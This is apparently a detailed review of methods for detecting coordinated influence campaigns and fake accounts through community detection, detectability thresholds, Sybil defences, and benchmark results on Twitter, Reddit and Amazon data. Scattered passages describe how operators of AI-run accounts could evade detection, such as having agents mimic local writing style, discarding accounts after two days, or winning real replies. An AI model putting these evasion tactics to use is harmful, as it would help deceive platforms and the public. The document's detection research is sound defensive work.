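*Unsupervised Detection of Persistent Communities in Dynamic Networks with Network Embeddings* (Le Coz, Cabanac and Figeac, 2026) tests whether clustering embeddings works better than grouping by links. The method reduces each embedding to two numbers and runs HDBSCAN at every time step. It then builds a "survival graph", whose nodes are the groups from each time step and whose links join groups that share enough members. Running Louvain on this graph combines the groups into communities that persist over time.

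The researchers wrote a generator for synthetic networks so that they would know the correct communities. It creates 500 accounts in three communities and runs for 25 steps. Two accounts interact in a given step with probability 0.1 if they share a community and 0.01 if they don't. Five accounts start moving to another community at each step. In one further scenario, a new community forms from parts of the old ones, and in another, two communities merge.

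The generator also gives accounts word counts as features, and each community has its own vocabulary. When every account had identical features, the graph neural networks produced nearly random groups, with adjusted mutual information (AMI) near 0. AMI is about 0 when agreement with the true groups is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. When the features clearly distinguished the communities, all three networks recovered most of the structure. The table compares their AMI with that of a conventional method, which groups each snapshot by modularity and matches the groups through a survival graph.

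| Method | Fixed communities, all accounts | Fixed communities, accounts that moved | New community | Merging communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGN | 0.942 | 0.805 | 0.832 | 0.790 |
| EvolveGCN | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.776 | 0.693 |
| GAT | 0.843 | 0.609 | 0.773 | 0.601 |
| Modularity and matching | 0.826 | 0.451 | 0.756 | 0.616 |

The neural networks' advantage was largest for accounts that had changed community. The modularity method also tended to miss the new community, finding three communities on average when there were four for most of the run.

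But the comparison favours the neural networks. Modularity used only the links, while the networks also received words generated from the true communities. EvolveGCN and GAT also trained on the true communities of 50 accounts. When an account moved, its vocabulary changed too, which made the move easier to detect. Someone running AI-operated accounts could remove this clue by instructing every account to write like the people around it.

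The advantage nearly disappeared on real data, a network of 2.6 million retweets among 19,483 accounts during the 2017 French presidential campaign. TGN scored 0.478 against the accounts' known political affiliations, modularity with matching scored 0.463, and GAT and EvolveGCN scored at most 0.231. TGN's small lead depended on a hand-checked vocabulary that the researchers built from the posts of each party's known supporters. When features from a French language model replaced that vocabulary, TGN's score fell to 0.357. Because each account's affiliation was fixed, the experiment could not test whether the method detects real changes of group.

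### Settings and repeated runs

The number of groups depends partly on the analyst's choice of the resolution parameter γ, which multiplies the chance term in modularity. For the two triangles, the best division at γ = 0.2 is a single group of six. At γ = 1 it is the two triangles, and at γ = 3 it is four groups, with A and B together, E and F together, and C and D each alone. In a real graph, a low value could merge a campaign with its audience, and a high value could split the campaign into fragments. Tardelli and colleagues found that their results were sensitive to this parameter.

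The weight ω can matter just as much. Mucha and colleagues grouped 1,640 university students using four layers, which represented different kinds of tie rather than different times. They found 1,036 communities with ω = 0, 122 with ω = 0.1 and 16 with ω = 1.

The analyst also chooses the reference model, and the usual one can fail for accounts with very many links. Clemente and Garlaschelli (2024), in *Linking Through Time*, cite a case in which it gave a probability of 43.5, when the maximum is 1, for a link between two hubs of the internet. The same error could occur for a campaign's main account if it is a hub.

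When embeddings are clustered, a network smaller than the minimum group size cannot form its own group. Le Coz and colleagues set the minimum to 200 for the French data, so the Iranian network of 35 accounts could not have appeared as a separate group. The choice of matching settings mattered less. In tests on the synthetic networks, 43% of the combinations they tried scored within 5% of the best. However, those networks had only a few large communities, which changed gradually.

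Most versions of Louvain visit accounts in random order, so two runs with the same settings can give different groups. In early tests, Blondel and colleagues found that the order had little effect on the modularity reached, but the groups may still have differed, because very different divisions can have nearly equal modularity. Using a fixed order would make every run identical, but it would hide how much the groups depend on that order.

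Rossetti and Cazabet describe a check that runs the algorithm many times and looks for accounts that stay together. If accounts A and B share a group in 97 of 100 runs but A and C do so in only 52, A and B belong to a stable core and C's membership is doubtful. Cores are also easier to follow from one snapshot to the next. Removing a few random accounts or links before each run makes the test stricter, since a real group should survive small gaps in the data.

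The analyst should also run the algorithm on shuffled copies of the graph in which each account keeps the same number of links. Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023), in a review also titled *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, warn that maximising modularity finds communities even in random graphs. If modularity is about as high in the shuffled graphs as in the real one, the groups may be due to chance.

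## How small or well mixed a group can be and still be found

An algorithm can find groups in a random graph that has none. It can also miss a real group, and is most likely to do so when the group is very small or its members have many ties to outsiders. Some of these limits apply to every algorithm that uses only links, but switching methods can avoid others.

### The detectability threshold

Researchers study these limits on graphs generated from a stochastic block model because they know the true groups in such graphs. In the simplest case, *n* accounts form two equal groups, and two accounts link with probability pᵢₙ if they share a group and pₒᵤₜ if they don't. Multiplying these probabilities by *n* gives the degree parameters cᵢₙ and cₒᵤₜ. Each group has n/2 members, so an account has on average cᵢₙ/2 links inside its group and cₒᵤₜ/2 outside it. The average total number of links per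 account, called the mean degree, is c = (cᵢₙ + cₒᵤₜ)/2.

If the graph is large and sparse, meaning that *c* stays fixed as the number of accounts grows, an algorithm can sort the accounts better than chance only if

cᵢₙ − cₒᵤₜ > 2√c

*Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks* (2011) predicted a threshold of this kind using methods from statistical physics, and mathematicians later proved it for two groups. Below the threshold, accounts still link more often within their own group, but the links no longer contain enough information to tell which accounts belong to which group.

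Two groups can be separated from the links alone only if the share of an account's ties that stay inside its own group exceeds 1/2 + 1/(2√c), where c is the mean degree. This threshold is about 66% at a mean degree of 10 and 55% at a mean degree of 100. If accounts with ten ties each kept 65% of them inside their group, no algorithm could separate the two groups using only the links.

To see why, let λ be the inside share minus the outside share, so that an inside share of 65% gives λ = 0.3. Suppose an analyst knew the groups of all the accounts *r* steps away from account A. There are about cʳ of them, and each one's group has a correlation of λʳ with A's. The strength of evidence depends on the square of the correlation, so their combined evidence is proportional to (cλ²)ʳ. With ten ties per account (c = 10) and λ = 0.3, cλ² is 0.9, and the evidence weakens with distance. With an inside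 share of 67%, λ is 0.34 and cλ² is 1.16, so the evidence grows with distance. The condition cλ² > 1 is another form of the threshold.

The same condition applies to *k* equal groups, where the inside share has to exceed λ + (1 − λ)/k. At a mean degree of 10, the threshold is 38% for ten groups and 32% for a hundred, compared with the 10% and 1% expected by chance.

According to *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (2026), the threshold still limits every algorithm with three or four groups when the mean degree is large, but not with five or more. An exhaustive search might then succeed below the threshold where faster methods fail. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) cites evidence that the running time would grow exponentially with a power of the number of accounts, which would make such a search little help in practice.

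It can also be easier to tell that groups exist than to find their members. Chin, Mossel and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound*, show this for graphs in which the number of groups grows with the number of accounts. For example, many small groups might produce more triangles than chance would, without showing which triangles come from groups.

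Their evidence that fast recovery fails below the threshold covers only graphs with far fewer than √n groups. For a million accounts, √n is a thousand, so the evidence doesn't cover groups that average much less than a thousand members. *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities (II)* (2025) studies graphs with more than √n groups, including a prediction that counting particular small patterns of links can recover the groups above a different threshold.

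### Persistent and changing membership

A series of snapshots makes weaker groups detectable, provided that accounts tend to stay in them. Ghasemian, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Detectability thresholds and optimal algorithms for community structure in dynamic networks*, derived the threshold for a model in which each account keeps its group from one snapshot to the next with probability η. Otherwise it draws a group at random, which may be the old one. The model generates new links in every snapshot. With many snapshots, detection requires

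cλ² > (1 − η²)/(1 + η²)

In effect, each account gains two neighbours, its own copies in the previous and next snapshots. A copy's group has correlation η with the account's current group, just as a neighbour's group has correlation λ. The table gives the result for two groups and a mean degree of 10.

| η | Accounts that switch groups at each step | Inside share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 66% |
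| 0.5 | 25% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 55% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 52% |
| 1 | None | Anything above 50% |

Replacing accounts should have much the same effect as moving them between groups, because a new account has no copy in earlier snapshots to provide evidence. An operator who replaces accounts quickly pushes the detection threshold back towards its value for a single snapshot.

The last row of the table assumes an unlimited supply of snapshots. Dall'Amico, Couillet and Tremblay (2020), in *Community detection in sparse time-evolving graphs with a dynamical Bethe-Hessian*, calculated thresholds for a limited number, *T*. If membership never changes, λ must exceed 1/√(cT), so four snapshots with a mean degree of 10 lower the required share from 66% to 58%. Ten snapshots lower it to 55%, the same as one graph with a mean degree of 100. Dall'Amico and colleagues also found that uneven degrees lower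 the threshold. If activity varies enough between accounts that the average squared activity is twice what it would be with equal activity, the single-snapshot threshold at a mean degree of 10 falls from 66% to 61%.

Ghasemian and colleagues tested their formula on simulated networks of 512 accounts, with 40 snapshots and a mean degree of 16. Their algorithm's accuracy fell to chance near the predicted threshold. But they gave the algorithm the true values of η and the link parameters, which nobody would have for an unknown campaign. The method that Dall'Amico and colleagues propose needs only η, which an analyst can estimate. For changing networks, the claim that every algorithm must fail below the threshold is still a conjecture.

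Clemente and Garlaschelli found that if ties inside a group last longer than other ties, a method that uses this difference can detect weaker groups. An operator who tells the same accounts to support one another every day would create such a difference.

### Modularity's resolution limit

An algorithm that maximises modularity can miss a group that is well above the detectability threshold. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) showed that maximising modularity tends to merge small groups in a large graph, even when each group is obvious on its own. This happens because the number of links expected by chance between two groups shrinks as the rest of the graph grows, so a few actual links are enough for the algorithm to merge them.

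Suppose two groups have *x* links between them, and their members have total link counts of D₁ and D₂. In a graph of *e* links, merging the groups raises modularity if

x > D₁D₂ / 2e

Take a campaign of 50 accounts that all interact with one another. It has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 internal links, so its members' link counts add up to 2,450 before any outside ties. In a graph of one million links, the formula gives these results:

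| Neighbouring group | Links to it that cause a merger |
|---|---|
| 10 fully linked accounts | 1 |
| Another 50 fully linked accounts | 4 |
| A fan club whose link counts total 100,000 | 129 |

Four links are very few, since two groups of 50 have 2,500 possible links between them. Merging with the fan club is probably a more realistic danger. If each campaign account interacted with three fans, the resulting 150 links would be enough to merge the campaign into the fan club, even though each campaign account would have 49 ties inside the campaign and only three outside it.

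Fortunato and Barthélemy also give two rules of thumb, whose thresholds fall on either side of 1,225 internal links. The first covers two equal groups with one link between them and one link each to the rest of the graph. They merge if each has fewer than about √(e/2) internal links, which is 707 here. Two groups of 38 fully linked accounts (703 links each) would merge, but two groups of 50 (1,225 links each) would not.

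Under the second rule, any group the algorithm finds with fewer than √(2e) internal links, here 1,414, may be a combination of smaller ones. A group with about 1,200 links could therefore be a single campaign or two groups of 35 accounts joined by one link. Fortunato and Barthélemy estimated that more than 95% of the 1,684 communities in an earlier study of Amazon products were small enough to need checking for smaller groups inside them.

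One way to check whether a group contains smaller ones is to run the algorithm again inside it. In a yeast gene network, this split 9 groups into 57. But the second run ignores links to the rest of the graph, so Fortunato and Barthélemy don't consider the procedure safe.

Adjusting the resolution parameter γ doesn't fully solve the problem. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that when group sizes vary widely, no value of γ avoids both merging small groups and splitting large ones, even when other methods detect the groups easily. The review *Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes that such variation is normal in real graphs. A social network, for example, might contain a campaign of 50 accounts alongside fan clubs of 50,000.

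The Constant Potts Model, an alternative to modularity, merges two groups only if the share of possible links that exist between them exceeds a density set by the analyst. The size of the rest of the graph makes no difference. At a density of 5%, two groups of 50 accounts merge only if more than 125 links connect them, compared with four under modularity. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) reports a proof that this model has no resolution limit in a formal sense, although the formal definition doesn't cover the whole problem. The analyst still has to choose a density without knowing how tightly the campaign's accounts interact.

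### Small dense groups in large graphs

The threshold for two equal groups says little about a few dozen accounts among millions. Taylor, Caceres and Mucha (2016), in *Super-resolution community detection for layer-aggregated multilayer networks*, studied the smallest group that a spectral method can find in a random graph. The method looks for an eigenvector of the modularity matrix that has large values for the group's members and small ones for everyone else. With *N* accounts, a probability *p* that two ordinary accounts link, and a probability ρ that two group members link, such an eigenvector appears only if the group has more than

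K* = √(Np(1 − p)) / (ρ − p)

members. For 10,000 accounts and p = 0.01, a fully linked group needs at least 11 members. If only a fifth of the pairs in the group are linked, it needs 53.

This limit is specific to the spectral method. Eight fully linked accounts would almost never occur by chance in this random graph, so a direct search for such sets would find a hidden group of eight. In a real social network, the same search would return many families, football teams and groups of colleagues.

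Combining snapshots can lower the limit or raise it. Adding up *L* snapshots, with the group active in *T* of them, multiplies K* by (√L)/T. For a fully linked group active in three snapshots, adding up just those three lowers K* from about 10 to 5.8, so a group of eight becomes detectable. Including six more snapshots without the group brings K* back to about 10. An analyst who adds up a whole year could therefore miss a campaign that lasted a week.

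Taylor and colleagues found a much larger improvement when they kept only repeated links. In the example, chance produces about 500,000 links in one snapshot. A pair of ordinary accounts has a 0.01³, or one in a million, chance of being linked in all three snapshots, so only about 50 of the 50 million pairs are. The group of eight keeps all 28 of its links, so it now stands out clearly.

Their example hid four fully linked groups of eight among 10,000 accounts, each present in three to nine of 32 snapshots. They calculated that no group was detectable in any single snapshot, but that one combination of window length and repetition threshold made all four detectable. They caution that no combination suits every group, because the best one depends on a group's size, density and duration.

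The calculation assumes that ordinary links in different snapshots are independent. On a social network they are not, because friends talk every day and fans keep replying to the same singer. Requiring links to repeat across snapshots would remove most coincidental ones, but it would leave many more organic links than the 50 in the example.

### Sybil defences and the Renren data

Researchers once hoped to detect fake accounts by their lack of ties to real people. In a Sybil attack, a single user controls many identities. Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2008) reasoned in *SybilGuard* that an attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to each other, but must persuade a real person to form each "attack edge", a tie between a fake account and a real one. A large group of fake accounts would then be connected to the rest of the network by only a few attack edges.

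A random walk, which follows a randomly chosen tie at each step, would rarely cross from real users into a region of fake accounts if few ties connect the two. Suppose a million real users have 20 ties each, and 100 of these ties are attack edges, which lead to fake accounts. Each step from the real region has about a 100 in 20 million chance of crossing an attack edge, so a walk of 2,000 steps has only about a 1% chance of reaching a fake account. With 100,000 attack edges, the walk would be almost certain to reach one.

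SybilGuard limits how many fake accounts a real user accepts by fixing the routes that walks take through the network. Each account sets in advance which tie a walk leaves by, depending on the tie it arrived by, so two walks that cross the same tie in the same direction stay together from then on. A real user accepts another account if enough of their walks meet. Walks from the fake region must cross an attack edge to reach real accounts, and for each attack edge the user accepts at most *w* fake accounts, where *w* is the number of steps in a walk. With *g* attack edges, a real user therefore accepts at most g × w fake accounts, with high probability.

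For a network of a million users, Yu and colleagues used walks of about 2,000 steps, so with 500 attack edges the bound is already a million fake accounts. A successor, SybilLimit, uses several shorter walks. According to the survey *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013), SybilLimit's guarantee holds as long as the number of attack edges grows more slowly than n/log n. For a million users, n/log n is about 72,000, but this is not an exact cutoff because the guarantee concerns growth rates.

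*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two other defences, one of which used no random walks. All four ranked accounts by how well connected they were to a trusted account. On a test network with two communities of 256 accounts each, all four rankings placed nearly the same 256 accounts first, those in the trusted account's community. The order within each community differed much more from one ranking to another.

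The defences were therefore doing a form of community detection, and Viswanath and colleagues found that ordinary community detection algorithms could do the same job. The defences also had the same weakness, working well only if all real users form one community. Real users often form several communities with few ties between them, so from a trusted account in one, real users in another can look just like fake ones. Changing the algorithm doesn't reliably solve this, and the survey *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017) reports a later warning that the choice of community detection method dramatically affects which accounts a defence identifies as fake.

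The assumption about attack edges did not hold on Renren, then China's largest social network with 120 million users. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied about 660,000 fake accounts that Renren had banned. Only 20% of them were friends with another fake account. The largest connected component contained 63,541 fake accounts, with 134,941 ties among themselves and 9.8 million ties to real users, or about 155 per fake account. Every component had more ties to real users than internal ties.

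Most ties between fake accounts seem to have been accidental. An operator trying to make new accounts look credible would probably have linked them to each other first, but these ties were scattered almost randomly through each account's history. Yang and colleagues traced the ties to software that looked for popular users to befriend and sometimes chose other fake accounts.

Other campaigns may mix less thoroughly than the Renren accounts, which mostly existed to spread advertising and probably belonged to many unrelated operators, whose accounts had no reason to befriend one another. SybilGuard was also designed for ties between people who trust each other, such as relatives and colleagues, rather than for casual online friendships. A co-action graph can still link fake accounts that aren't friends with one another.

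### When real people reply

Fake accounts thus had plenty of real friends long before language models could hold a conversation. On Renren, they could be detected by how they obtained those friends. In a set of 2,000 accounts that volunteers checked, real people accepted 26% of the fake accounts' friend requests, compared with 79% of ordinary users' requests. At these rates, a fake account has to send about 385 requests to gain 100 friends, while an ordinary user needs about 127.

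Fake accounts sent requests very quickly, and the strangers who accepted rarely knew each other. A classifier used these two signs, along with the share of incoming requests each account accepted, and correctly identified 99% of the fake accounts and 99% of the ordinary ones. Renren used a simpler version to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

A language model could weaken each of these signs. If better conversation raised the acceptance rate from 26% to 50%, the operator would need only 200 requests to gain 100 friends, and could spread them over a longer period. An agent that took part in one community's discussions for weeks might also gain friends who know each other. The Renren study ended in 2011, so it can't show how large these effects would be. Good conversation also doesn't guarantee an audience. IntelEye's co-founder said the company's agents had little success in boosting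 engagement.

Replies from real people would also push a campaign towards the detectability threshold. In the model with two equal groups, accounts with seven ties inside their group and three outside have an inside share of 70%, above the 66% needed at a mean degree of 10. If each account gains two more ties to the other group, the share falls to 58%, below the 64% needed at a mean degree of 12.

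An analyst can make it harder for agents to blend in by choosing more carefully what counts as a tie. If the graph counts every reply, an agent can easily add ties to real users by replying to a thousand strangers. Counting only exchanges in which both sides replied makes this harder, though a language model might be better than a script at getting strangers to reply. Ties based on co-actions are less vulnerable, since a stranger's reply doesn't hide the fact that 40 accounts promoted the same article within five minutes.

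### Accounts used only once or twice

As the six-account example showed, a single co-action can be a coincidence. The larger the network, the more often a pair has to act together to stand out. Suppose that on any given day, two unconnected users have a one in a thousand chance of sharing the same article within five minutes. A million users form about 500 billion pairs, so about 500 million pairs would do this on a given day. About 500,000 pairs would do it on two days in a row, 500 on three and less than one on four. In this simplified case, a pair of campaign accounts has to act together on four days to stand out by itself, so an operator who discards every account after two days would never create such a pair.

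Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, examined how reusing accounts exposes them even when they don't repeatedly appear together. To measure a campaign's effect, their method calculates how far the distribution of star ratings in each block of product reviews is from the product's usual one, then subtracts the distance that chance alone would produce. It uses the reviewers' identities only after these scores are fixed, giving each account the sum of the scores of the blocks it appeared in.

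Guo and colleagues tested this by altering real Amazon data. They changed six ratings in blocks of 30 reviews to five stars, then divided the same fake reviews among more or fewer invented accounts.

| Reviews per fake account | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 0.626 |
| 8 | 0.706 |
| 16 | 0.797 |

With one review per account, the method does no better than chance, because all 30 reviewers in a block get the same score from it. With more reviews per account, the fake accounts appear repeatedly in distorted blocks. Each appearance is weak evidence, because only 64% of the altered blocks had moved further from the product's usual ratings.

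The method was less necessary in that test than the table suggests. Counting each account's reviews gave an AUC above 0.99 as soon as the fake accounts had two reviews each, because the real reviewers seldom appeared more than once. In a fairer test, Guo and colleagues compared each fake account with an invented counterpart that had exactly the same activity in the unaltered data. Counting was then useless, and their method reached an AUC of 0.744 with eight reviews per account.

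A campaign can also change ratings in a way that makes it harder to detect. In a separate test on a narrower set of blocks, changing only three ratings brought many blocks closer to the product's usual ratings. The AUC fell to 0.182, which means the method usually ranked the fake accounts as less suspicious than their twins.

The block score worked best when combined with a pair score, which counted the products two accounts had both reviewed, excluding the first. In a mixture of accounts that distorted ratings and accounts that repeatedly acted in fixed teams, the block score had an AUC of 0.624 and the pair score 0.750. The sum of the two scores had an AUC of 0.874.

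Guo and colleagues exclude one-off attacks and disposable accounts from the method's scope, but the first stage may still detect that something has distorted a product's ratings. A platform could then give the suspect reviews less weight without deciding which reviewers were fake. The same approach might work for a sudden wave of comments under a political post, but the experiments covered only product reviews, and a post has no long history of ratings to define what is normal.

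### What the theorems assume

The thresholds for block models apply to random graphs in which links are independent once the groups are known, all groups are the same size and, in the basic version, every account has the same expected number of links. They also assume that the graph grows without limit. In a network of a few hundred accounts, the change from undetectable to detectable groups is gradual, with no sharp threshold.

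Social networks violate these conditions in ways that can help or hinder detection. Ghasemian and colleagues note that groups are easier to find when their average degrees differ, because an account's number of ties is then a clue to its group. But ordinary friendships are not independent. Two friends of the same person often know each other, which creates dense organic groups that an algorithm may pick out instead of the campaign. Operators can also change their accounts' behaviour to evade a graph-based detector, a possibility the theorems don't cover.

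The most useful assumption to relax is that the analyst has only the links, because links too weak to separate the groups on their own can still strengthen other evidence. Suppose the groups are just below the threshold, with ten ties per account and an inside share of 65%, but some feature of an account, such as its registration date, identifies its group correctly 60% of the time. A neighbour's feature then indicates the account's own group with probability 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.53. Ten neighbours together provide about 90% as much evidence as the account's own feature, and accounts further away add more.

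The clue must be something the operator can't easily control, which rules out biographies and writing style. Registration times, login locations and payment details are harder to vary across hundreds of accounts, but usually only the platform has them. A few accounts already confirmed as part of the campaign can serve the same purpose, because the analyst can follow links from them to other accounts.

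## Tests on past influence operations

Researchers can also test a detector on accounts that a platform has already confirmed as part of a campaign. Most of the public examples come from Twitter. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè et al., 2023) reports that Twitter released more than 141 datasets on influence operations from 21 countries, with every tweet the accounts had posted. The accounts in that study were active between 2010 and 2020, before language models were widely used.

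### What the labels record

In these data, an account is labelled as part of an operation if Twitter removed it and linked it to one. As Luceri and colleagues point out, nobody outside Twitter knows exactly how it found these accounts. If Twitter caught a campaign partly because its accounts reposted the same tweets, a detector that looks for shared reposts will do well on that campaign. Campaigns that Twitter missed are absent from the data, or their accounts may be labelled organic.

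Researchers have to collect the organic accounts themselves. Luceri and colleagues used accounts that had tweeted a campaign's hashtags while it was active. These are harder to tell apart from campaign accounts than random users would be, because both groups discuss the same subjects. But the data include the full history of each campaign account and at most 100 tweets per organic account for each operation. In the Chinese data, 5,191 campaign accounts have an average of about 2,700 tweets each, and 76,286 organic accounts have about 46 each. Busy accounts are more likely to be linked by chance, so some of the apparent coordination may come from how researchers collected the data.

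### Combining five kinds of similarity

Luceri and colleagues built five co-action graphs for campaigns from six countries, counting Egypt and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as one. The graphs connected accounts that reposted the same tweets, shared the same web links, used the same sequence of hashtags, quickly reposted the same users, or wrote similar text. No single graph worked for every campaign. Quick reposts connected 71% of the Cuban campaign accounts but 11% of the Egyptian and Emirati ones. Web links connected 94% of the Russian accounts and 44% of the Cuban ones. A fused graph, which connects two accounts if any of the five graphs does, included between 84% and 97% of the accounts in each country's campaigns.

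The fused graph also contains organic accounts, so the next step is to separate them from the accounts in influence operations. Earlier studies flagged accounts with very strong links, and their thresholds gave a mean AUC between 0.47 and 0.61, depending on the graph. Luceri and colleagues instead ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts linked to many other well-linked accounts. This gave an AUC of about 0.83 on the fused graph. The ranking can detect accounts that resemble many others only slightly.

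Training on labeled accounts improved the results further. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, classified accounts using node2vec embeddings of the fused graph, with a mean AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 0.96. These figures come from tenfold cross-validation, in which the researchers split the accounts into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine.

Dividing accounts at random makes the task easier. If a Mother-Child network has 100 commenters, about 90 will be in the training set, and the other ten will comment on posts by the same account, M. The classifier only has to recognise more of M's commenters. Platforms face this task once they have found most of a campaign, but success at it is weak evidence that the classifier can find a new campaign.

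### ALETHEIA on Reddit and X

*ALETHEIA* (Saeed, King and Huang, 2025) also divided accounts at random. Its Reddit data come from a Russian campaign that ran from 2015 to 2018. Reddit identified 944 of the campaign's accounts, of which 335 had actively posted. The organic accounts belong to users who replied to the campaign or reused the title of one of its posts. Together, the accounts form a graph with 46,000 nodes and 273,000 edges, where each edge represents a reply or a repeated title.

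GraphSAGE embeds each account using measures of its place in the graph, such as its numbers of incoming and outgoing links. The best version also uses an OpenAI text model's embeddings of the account's latest 100 posts. A random forest then classifies the accounts using the GraphSAGE embeddings. The table gives percentages for Reddit, including those from a text-only test with a different text model, SBERT.

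| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction features from earlier work | 95.3 | 90.3 | 92.7 |
| Text alone (SBERT) | 69.4 | 50.7 | 58.6 |
| GraphSAGE without text | 96.7 | 92.2 | 94.4 |
| GraphSAGE with OpenAI text embeddings | 99.4 | 93.7 | 96.4 |

The reported recall is probably higher than the share of campaign accounts the system found. Recall equals AUC for every method tested on Reddit, which would happen if both were averaged over the two classes and calculated from yes-or-no decisions. If so, and if nearly all organic accounts were classified correctly, the best version found about 87% of the campaign accounts. That would still be a strong result, especially as very few of the flagged accounts would be organic. However, Saeed and colleagues do not say whether they hid the test accounts' labels while training GraphSAGE. If the labels were not hidden, the embeddings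 could already encode them.

On X, the average F1 over campaigns from five countries was even higher, at 98%, but the data make the task much too easy. They contain no posts by organic accounts, which appear in the graph only because a campaign account replied to, reposted or mentioned them. Every recorded action is therefore by a campaign account, and a rule that flagged every account with a recorded action would almost always be right. GraphSAGE can learn this rule because its features count incoming and outgoing links separately. The rule would be useless on a platform's full log, which also records the actions of organic accounts.

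Saeed and colleagues also report that the model still worked after they added random links to the organic accounts. These links make the background noisier, but they do not imitate a campaign whose accounts interact mostly with accounts outside it.

ALETHEIA's second task is to forecast which accounts will interact in the following week. It passes GraphSAGE's weekly embeddings to a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one week to the next. Trained on the first 80% of weeks and tested on the last 10%, it reached an average AUC of 96.6%. But its inputs include each account's true label, so it cannot discover unknown campaign accounts.

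The negative examples were random pairs of accounts, which are often easy to rule out. In the Russian data for this task, only 416 of 234,000 accounts belong to the campaign, so about one random pair in 280 includes a campaign account, whereas every real link does. The model without the recurrent network still scored only 0.50 on these data, so it evidently did not use this difference.

### Comparing messages over time

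Campaign accounts that avoid interacting with one another may still repeat the same message. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (Gerard, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) links accounts by the narratives they share. The method embeds every post and groups posts with similar meanings into narratives. Two accounts get a strong link if they post about the same narratives in similar proportions, with rare narratives counting for more. Accounts that used a language model only to reword their posts would probably still be linked, but so would sincere supporters of the same cause.

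The temporal version, t-CANE, compares accounts separately in each period. If two accounts are similar enough to be compared in a period, their new link weight is

0.8 × current similarity + 0.2 × previous weight

When two accounts share nothing in a period, the weight between them shrinks by 20%. For example, if two accounts start with a weight of zero and have a similarity of 0.5 in each of the first two periods, their weight rises to 0.40 and then 0.48. If they share nothing in the third period, it falls to 0.38.

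Gerard and colleagues embedded the graphs with node2vec, classified the accounts with a random forest and used fivefold cross-validation. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for campaign and organic accounts.

| Method | China macro-F1 | China AUC | Iran macro-F1 | Iran AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused graph | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Narratives without time | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
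| t-CANE | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

On the Chinese data, t-CANE's precision was 1.00 and its recall 0.75, both averaged over the two classes. Since it flagged almost no organic accounts, it must have found only about half of the campaign accounts. Using time helped mainly because the method compared accounts period by period. Averaging those comparisons gave a macro-F1 of 0.79, and the rule for updating weights added 0.04.

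t-CANE reached 95% of its best AUC with only 5% of each account's posts. That sounds promising for new accounts, but 5% of an average Chinese campaign account's history is still about 130 tweets. All the accounts also came from campaigns represented in training, and Gerard and colleagues did not test the method on a later period or on an influence operation that was absent from training.

### Community features and bot labels

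*BotCF* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing an account's community helps a graph network recognise bots. The method estimates how strongly each account belongs to each of several communities in the follower graph. It combines these estimates with text and profile features, then classifies each account using message passing over follower links.

BotCF's community features added about one percentage point of accuracy, raising it from 85.7% to 86.5% on TwiBot-20 and from 80.0% to 81.3% on TwiBot-22. Four other graph networks gained about 0.5 to 1.7 points. These results are close to those of BotDGT, which uses an account's history instead. On TwiBot-22, BotCF's precision of 76% and F1 of 58% imply that it missed more than half of the bots.

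The small gain may be partly due to how the method computes communities. It analyses the training and test graphs separately, so community numbers in one do not correspond to those in the other. The classifier could still learn whether accounts with a clear community are more likely to be bots, but it could not reliably learn which communities contain them.

BotCF achieved its highest accuracy, 98.2%, on Cresci-2015, a dataset of 1,950 humans and 3,351 bots. Its creators bought the bots from three websites and used human accounts that they or social scientists had verified. The labels are probably reliable, but a high score may only mean that a detector recognises the kinds of bots those websites sold around 2015.

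As in BotDGT's tests, the labels in all three datasets only separate bots from humans. We can use them to test whether community features help detect automation, but not whether a detected community is a campaign.

### New accounts, later years and new campaigns

Researchers often say that a detector "generalises" when it works on accounts left out of training. Those accounts may come from a campaign included in the training data, from a later period, or from a new campaign. Most of the scores above come from the first and easiest test, in which the new accounts share targets and habits with the training accounts.

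Luceri and colleagues also trained on accounts active up to a given year and tried to identify accounts that joined an operation later. F1 rose as more years of data became available and exceeded 0.70 by 2017, compared with 0.78 when they divided the accounts at random. Precision was nearly perfect, so the errors were mostly missed accounts. But node2vec is transductive, so its graph must have included the later accounts' actions, with only their labels missing. Many of these accounts may also have belonged to operations that had already started.

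*IOHunter* (Minici, Luceri and colleagues, 2025) reports the hardest test. Its model starts from the fused graph and describes each account by its number of links and the average SBERT embedding of its posts. An attention step uses the graph features to weight the text features, and vice versa. A two-layer graph network then classifies the account.

Minici and colleagues first trained the model on a random 60% of each country's accounts, tuned it on 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%. They then trained it on five countries and tested it on the sixth. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent for both tests and the fall between them in percentage points.

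| Country tested | Share of campaign accounts | Random split | Country absent from training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 10.6% | 99.1 | 91.0 | 8.1 |
| Cuba | 2.3% | 98.9 | 89.9 | 9.0 |
| Russia | 38.4% | 92.3 | 79.8 | 12.5 |
| UAE | 35.7% | 98.8 | 83.9 | 14.8 |
| Iran | 32.2% | 96.6 | 72.8 | 23.8 |
| China | 3.3% | 92.9 | 58.1 | 34.8 |
| Average | | 96.4 | 79.3 | 17.2 |

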